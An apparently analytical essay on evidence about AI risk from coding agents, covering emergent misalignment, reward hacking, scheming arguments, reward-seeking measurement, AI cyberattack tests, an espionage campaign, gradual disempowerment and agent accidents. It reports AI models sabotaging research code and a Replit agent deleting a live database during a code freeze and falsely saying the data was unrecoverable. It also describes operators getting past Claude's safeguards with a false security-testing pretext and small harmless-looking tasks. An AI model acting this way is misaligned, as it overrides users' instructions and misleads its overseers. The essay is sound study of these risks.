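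I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here r\* is what the designer wants and r̂ is the proxy reward that the agent maximises. The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about what the designer wants. On the right, V̄ and σ̄ are the average and standard deviation of the value that results from the best arbitrary objective. D measures how far apart two probabilities are, and grows as good outcomes become rarer among all possible outcomes. Finally, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest exact outcome to reach, if it tried.

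A safe proxy must contain a minimum amount of information, which may be enormous. It has to pick out good outcomes from a vast number of bad ones, and it has to do this many times, because most exact outcomes will turn out to be unreachable and the agent will then move to the next one on its list. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

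The conclusion depends heavily on those guesses. Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any developer could supply. The requirement becomes impossible to meet in practice only if good outcomes are astronomically rare. Marklund and colleagues think they are, and may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

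The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes belong to known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. They argue that the requirement would still be very large. But human preferences have far more structure than that, and language models have already learned much of it from text.

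The paper also reports a more encouraging result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy containing very little information can lead to better results than uninformed action, provided that the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Developers already limit optimisation by penalising a model for drifting too far from its starting point and by ending training early. However, these limits also restrict what the agent can usefully do.

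It is less clear how the theorem applies to the coding agents that companies deploy. The imaginary agent maximises its reward while it runs the grid. A deployed coding agent has usually stopped learning, so it acts on the habits it learned in training. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system would be safe. The answer depends on how habits learned on programming exercises carry over to other work.

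### Does the habit spread?

The first striking evidence came from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature in January 2026. Betley, Warncke and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws, with no tests for the model to cheat on. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, whereas the original rarely did.

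The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. Nature Asia reports that the researchers found it in several models, including one from Alibaba, and that how the behaviour spreads between tasks remains unclear.

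*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two of their comparisons in which the effect did not appear. The training examples contained secure code in one and insecure code with an educational purpose in the other, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. A plausible explanation is that the model learned something about the sort of assistant that would slip a security hole into a user's program without a good reason, and then answered other questions as that assistant might.

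This was still far from ordinary training, because the researchers showed the model bad examples instead of letting it discover a trick. They also chose the questions, and most of the answers were unobjectionable. The model only wrote answers, and writing something alarming about enslaving people is not an attempt to do it. In *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the misalignment was surprisingly broad "in some cases".

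MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or in invented documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. Models that learned to cheat then behaved badly in evaluations unrelated to those tasks. The Decoder reports that when the researchers asked the model for help with the code for the study itself, it tried to sabotage the work.

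MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to correct the misalignment with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers provide the reward. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming contexts. This is a particular problem for coding agents, because a company that assessed the model by chatting with it would have found little wrong.

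The researchers had more success with a stranger remedy, inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions told the model that reward hacking was acceptable. IBTimes UK, in *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, reports that blatant misalignment almost disappeared, and that Anthropic already uses the technique in training Claude. The result fits Betley's comparison with educational code. In both experiments, bad behaviour did not spread, or spread much less, when there was an acceptable reason for it.

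The instruction does not close the loophole, so a model may still cheat on its tests. In a separate study, however, Anthropic trained a model on examples of test-cheating paired with prompts that asked for it, and the model did not learn to cheat. It is uncertain how far to trust this remedy, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, which then reappears only in particular contexts.

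Golechha and colleagues ran their experiments to find out whether Anthropic's result would hold for other models and other training software. They used revised versions of its six evaluations. Although cheating was common, the spread was patchy:

| How the models learned of the loopholes | Overall misalignment in the listed runs | Score on the "frame a colleague" test |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt | 4.0% to 6.4% | 4% to 27% |
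| From invented documents | 5.7% to 12.8% | 15% to 65% |

The figures from the prompt experiment come from the most misaligned runs, so they are not typical. The effect was also narrower than the overall score suggests. The run with an overall score of 12.8% scored 65% on a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, but only 2.5% on questions from Betley's study. The overall score appears to be a simple average of the six tests. If so, the colleague test accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points.

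Comparison runs without loopholes make the results harder to interpret. The small Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even when it could not cheat, whereas the larger one showed a clear increase that depended on cheating. Two of the four models became more misaligned after reading the invented documents, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this in their models. Some of the apparent effect of cheating may therefore come from reading about it. When Golechha and colleagues combined the prompt with the documents, the largest model ended up less misaligned than it started.

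They also found that when they penalised the larger Olmo model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, it still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an attempt to solve the problem properly. This could make cheating harder to catch by reading a model's reasoning.

These studies show that a bad habit learned on code can spread to other behaviour, but not that it usually does. How far it spreads varies a great deal with the model and with how the training presents the habit.

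### Many goals, one training record

Ngo and colleagues make a theoretical argument that goes further than any of these experiments. They point out that rewards reinforce behaviour, and that more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. They describe an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed a key for each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it always made sense to collect every key. When the researchers then provided more keys than boxes, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it could not use.

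Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It is misalignment rather than ordinary error, because better planning would only have helped the agent collect useless keys faster.

"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" predicts that a model will favour goals that consistently go with reward, and gives three reasons why some of these might be unwanted. First, if graders make the same mistake across many tasks, a model can learn to exploit it, for instance by being convincing instead of being right. Second, a model may fixate on how the reward is delivered, such as the number the grader records. Third, it may learn a goal that only happened to accompany success. Many tasks require resources, for example, so training may repeatedly reinforce gathering them. A coding agent could therefore come to aim at pleasing the reviewer, raising the test score or securing more computing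 time.

Good habits can generalise too, so bad goals are not inevitable. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. Ngo and colleagues expect advanced systems to learn a mixture of good and bad goals. They think the good goals might restrain the bad ones, but doubt they would do so reliably. For example, a capable system that cared about both making money and being honest might find schemes that barely met its own standard of honesty but didn't meet ours.

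The most worrying possibility is a model that has a long-term goal and knows it is in training. Whatever the goal was, the model would have a reason to earn high rewards, because a model that does well is more likely to reach deployment with its goals intact. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and others call it scheming. One would expect a perfect training record from a scheming model as well as from a well-meaning one.

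Carlsmith turned this into a counting argument in *Scheming AIs*. A model that behaves well for its own sake needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high rewards. Since there are more possible schemers, one should expect training to produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, that the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways for a model to end up doing it.

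Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They describe a neural network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that fit the examples is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of those rules give nonsense for the other pairs. By Carlsmith's reasoning, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on everything else, but it learned to add.

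They argue that it is a mistake to treat every possibility as equally likely. Dice can come to rest on a corner, for example, but almost never do. In another experiment, researchers deliberately searched for networks that fitted the training examples but did little better than chance on new ones. They found many, often close to the network that ordinary training produces, but training avoided them and its network got 98.5% of the new examples right. Thorstad objected to the power-seeking theorems on similar grounds.

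One reply is that memorisation used to be a serious problem and researchers solved it after a lot of work, so its absence today does not show that earlier researchers were wrong to expect it. Nobody yet has an equally dependable remedy for scheming. This reply is partly persuasive, but Belrose and Pope also note that larger networks usually generalise better than smaller ones, which is not what the counting argument would lead us to expect.

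The parody has a more serious problem. A network that has merely memorised its examples fails on new ones, so anybody can detect this with a fresh set of problems, but a scheming model would solve those too. The agent with the keys had also generalised its skill well, and only its aim was wrong. Evidence that networks perform well on new problems of a familiar kind therefore doesn't show whether a model is well-meaning or scheming.

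Belrose and Pope also argue, independently of the parody, that an AI system does not have a separate component containing its "real" goal, with general problem-solving machinery attached. Such a design would be inefficient, because the machinery would have to be ready to serve goals that never arose. On their view, a goal is a convenient description of a pattern in behaviour, so there is no fact about whether a frog is really aiming at flies or at little black dots. An agent that games tests has learned to do so in certain situations, and calling this behaviour a goal does not make it more general.

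The counting argument seems to be weak evidence, and Belrose and Pope are right that a large number of conceivable goals proves very little. Ngo's argument is stronger because it relies on particular goals that training would tend to reinforce, not on the number of possible goals, and experiments could test for at least one of them.

### Following the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested whether models aim at whatever the grader rewards. It defines a "reward-seeking" model as one that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader wants. This differs from reward hacking. A model might hack rewards by always skipping difficult tests out of habit, with no idea that a grader exists, while a reward-seeking model might never cheat if it believed the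 grader would punish cheating.

In one example, a user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a repeated operation in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often they used comprehensions. If the first copy used them 70% of the time and the second 40%, the "grader gap" would be 30 percentage points. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model might use comprehensions more often simply from having read about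 them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run included no safety training, and the grader gap rose as it went on. The gap stayed close to zero when the documents set other authorities against each other, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general.

They checked the measure on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The gap was 86 points in one of these, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The other had learned to hack less thoroughly and changed much less.

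The effect extended beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without the tool. What the model believed the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise late in training than early in training. A model might therefore score well on an honesty test only because it thinks honesty is being graded.

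This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something resembling an unwanted goal, but it comes mainly from one training run, at stages before the safety training a product would receive. It should not trouble Belrose and Pope much, because it concerns a measurable pattern of behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of the same thing in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

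It does not establish that the model has lasting goals of its own. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and the researchers' definition deliberately covers both. The difference matters because a model that only seeks approval might do nothing in particular once grading stopped, while a deceptively aligned one would then pursue its other aim.

To show that a model has a lasting goal, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same aim in unrelated settings, including some where it expected doing so to reduce its reward. MacDiarmid's model is hard to classify because it behaved well in conversation and badly when programming. It may have learned a bad habit that only programming triggers, or it may have had one aim throughout and hidden it in conversation.

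## Can general AI cause large-scale harm without seeking power?

An AI system with no lasting goals could still do great harm if somebody told it to. People could also suffer great harm that nobody intended if companies and governments came to rely on AI so much that they no longer needed most human work. Carlsmith's six premises cover neither case, so refuting them would not remove either danger.

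### From repairing software to attacking it

Looking for a security flaw takes almost the same work as fixing a bug. If a booking form crashes whenever somebody enters an unusually long name, a programmer reads the code, finds the mistaken assumption about names, finds an input that triggers the crash and changes the code. Someone looking for a security flaw leaves the fault in place and checks whether it lets them read or change something they shouldn't. Coding agents suit both jobs because they can see almost at once whether an attempt worked. An attacker also needs other skills, such as moving through an unfamiliar network without alerting its owners.

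The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes software engineering as a related but broader skill, and the two have improved at similar rates. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It puts the doubling time for METR's software tasks at 4.2 months. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that internal tests of its Astra model showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity.

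Programming and hacking skills may improve together because of a common cause, such as better general reasoning, so the correlation doesn't prove that training on programming makes a model a better hacker. But it would be surprising if a model could repair complicated software very well but not find flaws in it.

### Simulated attacks

AISI builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and tells models to break into them. One, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and several OpenAI models.

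| Simulated network | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

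With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be partly luck. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were also easy targets, because nobody was defending them and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had succeeded. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's only unsuccessful run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem.

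Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons not to read too much into this. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A mistake in the set-up let them reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

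The test is therefore strong evidence about unmonitored networks but much weaker evidence about monitored ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a company whose security staff don't check the logs over the weekend has more reason to worry than one whose staff respond within minutes.

OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra was unusually dangerous in this respect. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In tests led by experts,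 Astra had found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system.

OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged the evidence itself, so AISI's later result is a useful partial outside check. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with Astra's broad release, two days after the announcement. It initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to persuade the models to ignore their restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore got past Astra, although OpenAI's separate filters might have caught some of them.

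### A coding product used for spying

Attackers have already used a coding agent for most of their work in at least one case, according to Anthropic. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that it detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

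The operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the most important steps. Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

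This is Anthropic's own account. MITRE, which catalogues attackers' methods, also lists the campaign, but its entry is worded so much like Anthropic's account that it provides little independent confirmation. If the account is right, the attack didn't require an AI system with unwanted goals, because Claude was following instructions from people who had lied to it.

Spying on 30 organisations is far less harmful than causing mass casualties. To kill many people, an attacker would probably have to disable something that lives depend on, such as a hospital or a power supply, and keep it disabled. Cooling Tower is the most relevant of AISI's tests because it concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. But three successes on a small, undefended simulation don't show that a model could black out a country. An attack that reaches California's lower threshold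 of $1 billion in damage seems much more plausible, since it wouldn't have to injure anyone.

### Whether defenders can get there first

The same skill can remove flaws before anybody exploits them. Anthropic uses this argument to explain why it keeps releasing capable models, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage case. Defenders have some advantages, because they can search their own code before releasing it and one repair protects every customer who installs it. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws and models become good enough to find nearly all of them, attackers could have fewer opportunities than they do now.

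However, a repair protects only the people who install it. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems that nobody can repair. He acknowledges that none of this advice is new, and organisations that have ignored it for years may well keep ignoring it.

Defenders also benefit from having the best models before attackers do, but that lead may be short. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to a small group. Within a month, GPT-5.5 nearly matched it, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 was already on general release, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI had found a way around its cyber safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI then updated them.

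Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, lagged the best models on cyber tasks by six to ten months in 2025. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but that comparison doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding flaws, and OpenAI was disclosing to the affected software's maintainers two flaws that Astra had found. Neither organisation says how many serious flaws defenders fix before attackers use them, which would be the most useful figure. The defenders' case is persuasive in the long run for well-maintained software, but much less so for a hospital running a system that its supplier stopped updating ten years ago.

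The risk of cyber misuse comes mainly from the model's capability and would exist without a coding product. Claude Code was convenient for the spies, but they built their own framework around it, largely from openly available tools, and could probably have used another capable model. The coding business adds to the risk indirectly, because customers pay for good programming, which gives companies a reason to train a skill that attackers also want. It also makes that skill available to the people who repair software.

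### Why biology is different

Biological misuse matters more to arguments about extinction, because a pandemic could kill far more people than most imaginable cyberattacks. But an AI's performance at programming is little evidence of this danger, because laboratory work is slower and depends on different skills. A coding agent can run its program a hundred times in an afternoon, whereas a person growing cells may wait days to learn whether a step worked. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something looks wrong.

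Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners with such work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

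The result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In a pooled analysis done afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models have improved since mid-2025.

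The trial is still a reason not to infer from a model's programming skill that it can help in a laboratory. The participants had models that could already write a lot of software, yet the average benefit was probably modest. Better programming might help with biology done on a computer, but it wouldn't give a beginner materials or practice. Here too, the risk comes from what a model can do, and selling the model as a programmer adds very little to that risk. Coding work therefore provides its best evidence about the form of misuse less likely to kill people on an enormous scale.

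### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose control of their future without an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

Their argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures now serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though less obviously, that these institutions need people's work and judgement.

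A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. It also needs officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems took over most of this work and the government were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits, citizens could still vote, but the government would lose much less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them.

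Competition might lead companies and governments to bring this about, even if nobody wanted the result. A firm that has people check every decision is slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI decide, and a country that insists on human officials may fall behind one that does not. The effects could spread from one institution to another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

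In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable, perhaps even rich, but no longer have much say in where society goes. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to meet their basic needs. It classifies this process as unintentional.

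One objection is that institutions can correct each other. A government could, for instance, tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state just when the state needed them less. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the remedy would fail. Pensioners in many democracies depend on the state and still have considerable political influence, although they live among workers whom the state needs.

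Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main actor and people as bystanders. He argues that the scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as organised opposition. He still thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause sudden social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

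Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that those who resist will lose to competitors who do not. They propose international coordination and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. Jedlička is right, though, that they say little about how people would fight back. Much of this disagreement is about timing, because resistance works best while institutions still need the people who resist, and a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the workers.

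The argument is weakest in its step from lost influence to extinction. Oil states often share some of their wealth to keep important groups loyal, and a government that has little need of its citizens may still have no reason to let them starve. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that oil states still need people to staff their police and armies, so they are an imperfect guide to how a state that needs hardly anyone would behave.

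### What coding agents show about human influence

Coding agents provide some evidence for the early part of this argument. Programming is skilled intellectual work, and companies have begun handing it to AI systems because it is cheap and their competitors do it too, so it is hard to argue that automation will stop at routine tasks.

Coding agents provide almost no evidence for the later part of the argument, in which people lose influence. An agent that writes a shop's payment code doesn't decide what the shop sells, and the customers are still people. The share of code that AI writes measures work rather than influence, and a programmer who directs ten agents may have more influence than before. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more relevant measures, including AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money these systems spend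 without supervision.

Evidence from one occupation also cannot show whether displaced workers will find other valuable things to do, as many did after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people at nearly all intellectual work. Programming is only one example of such work, and it suits AI unusually well because its results are quick to check.

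Coding agents might still speed the process up, because they make it cheaper to write software that automates other jobs, such as processing insurance claims. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that people invest less in skills they expect machines to take over. If students stop learning to program for this reason, fewer people will later be able to check the agents' work or do without them.

Gradual disempowerment is a risk of deployment, because even a very capable model cannot displace anyone if nobody uses it. The risk depends on deployment in many fields besides software. If banks, ministries and newspapers handed their decisions to AI, keeping people in charge of programming would do little to preserve human influence.

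## How much damage could coding agents do in ordinary companies?

A coding agent can delete a company's records in seconds. The accidents that companies have described so far stopped a service for hours or days, and most victims got their data back. Such a mistake would be catastrophic only if it reached many companies at once, or a system that lives depend on, before anyone could undo it.

### From a request to the live system

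An agent assigned to fix the online shop that sometimes charges a customer twice starts on an engineer's laptop, usually with the same access to files as the engineer. It also inherits the engineer's cloud credentials, deployment tokens (strings of characters that work like passwords for programs) and connections to live databases, according to @IT, a Japanese technology site summarising the software company Docker's review of accidents. Agents also read configuration files, which may contain more passwords. An agent assigned to repair one payment function may therefore be able to change almost anything the engineer could.

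At this stage a sandbox can limit what the agent reaches, and its software can prompt the engineer for approval before running a command. Version control keeps earlier versions of the code, so the engineer can also undo changes if a copy exists elsewhere. A developer described in TechRadar's *'I broke something'* had no such copy. He had told an agent to work only on duplicates of his files, but the test folder contained shortcuts to the originals. When the agent cleaned up the folder, it followed the shortcuts and deleted about 48,000 live files and the stored version history in under two minutes. The only source for this is the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

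Next, the agent runs tests, ideally against a development database of invented customers. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to look for, and an agent may have learned to pass them without writing correct code. A colleague then reads and approves the change, and an automatic system installs it on the shop's servers. A careful company releases the new version to perhaps 1% of customers first, and its engineers return to the old one if errors rise.

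Returning to the old version restores the program but doesn't reverse what the new one did. If the new version refunded the wrong customers, the shop has to find them and ask for the money back. If it damaged the order records, the shop can restore a backup but will lose any orders that arrived after the backup was made.

Tests, review and staged release apply to code, but they don't stop a command that the agent runs directly on a live system, because the command takes effect before any reviewer sees it. The best-documented accidents happened this way.

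### Accidents at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build and run software online. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to @IT, Lemkin had repeated the instruction eleven times, and the agent had reasoned that recreating the tables was the cleanest repair. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

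When Lemkin questioned the agent, it also wrote that it had panicked. That explanation is poor evidence of the cause because a language model produced it in response to his questions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave the more useful explanation that an agent working in development had been able to delete production data. He called this unacceptable and wrote, in a post quoted by The Stack, that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click.

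Replit then began separating the two databases automatically. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now works on the development database and, for most apps, can see live data only through a read-only copy. This is a much better safeguard than another instruction would have been, because it works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar accident in April 2026 while using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request deleted the production database and the backups stored with it, causing a 30-hour outage. The agent had found a token on disk that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in a post quoted in The Daily WTF's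 *Empty Pockets* that nobody there knew the token could also delete production data.

The cloud provider, Railway, accepted part of the blame. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and now holds all deletions for 48 hours.

The companies and the press disagree more about a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent change a system and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting a service for 13 hours. One of the newspaper's unnamed sources, quoted by PC Gamer, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

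Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It says that the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", as The Decoder reported, and said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

The two accounts are compatible. An engineer had wider permissions than Amazon intended, and the agent used them. Amazon is right that any tool with those permissions could have caused the outage. Its remedy of mandatory peer review for access to production is sensible. But calling the agent's involvement a "coincidence" seems too strong. @IT describes the original task as a minor bug fix, and few engineers would respond to a minor bug by deleting the whole environment.

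Amazon's shopping business may have had larger problems. A briefing note reported by the Financial Times in March 2026 linked several incidents with a "high blast radius" to AI-assisted changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*. Senior engineers would now have to approve such changes. Amazon attributed a six-hour disruption of its main shopping site to a faulty code deployment, but has not confirmed that AI caused it.

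The agents in these cases had access to live systems that their tasks didn't require. We can't tell from these cases how often agents cause accidents, because dramatic failures attract attention while nobody reports uneventful bug fixes, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about failures that outsiders haven't noticed.

### Asking a person first

One safeguard is to make the agent ask before it does anything risky. Claude Code originally asked before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some developers turned the questions off.

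Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people refuse dangerous commands when approving a coding agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate model that examines each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

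Anthropic was measuring its own product, and published the result to explain why it was making the checker the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own customer records were at risk, but knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. The exact percentages probably don't apply to ordinary work, but these limitations don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

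Anthropic's data on real use also suggest that people pay attention to questions worth thinking about, but much less to permission requests that come dozens of times a day. Users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most requests are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Adding a tired reviewer to the checker would have stopped few additional dangerous commands. In the experiment, the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so the two safeguards together would still have let through 110. If the two had failed independently, we would expect the testers to have refused about 16.

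Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and a model graded the sessions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the checker missed much more than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it did not monitor file edits.

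Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This is consistent with its experiment, because people have limited attention, and someone who examines one important change a week may do far better than someone who answers fifty approval requests an hour.

### When an agent loses sight of a prohibition

An agent can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in the text it is given. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the agent's software replaces the early history with a summary. The summary records the goal and the progress so far, but it can easily leave out what the agent must not do and still seem complete.

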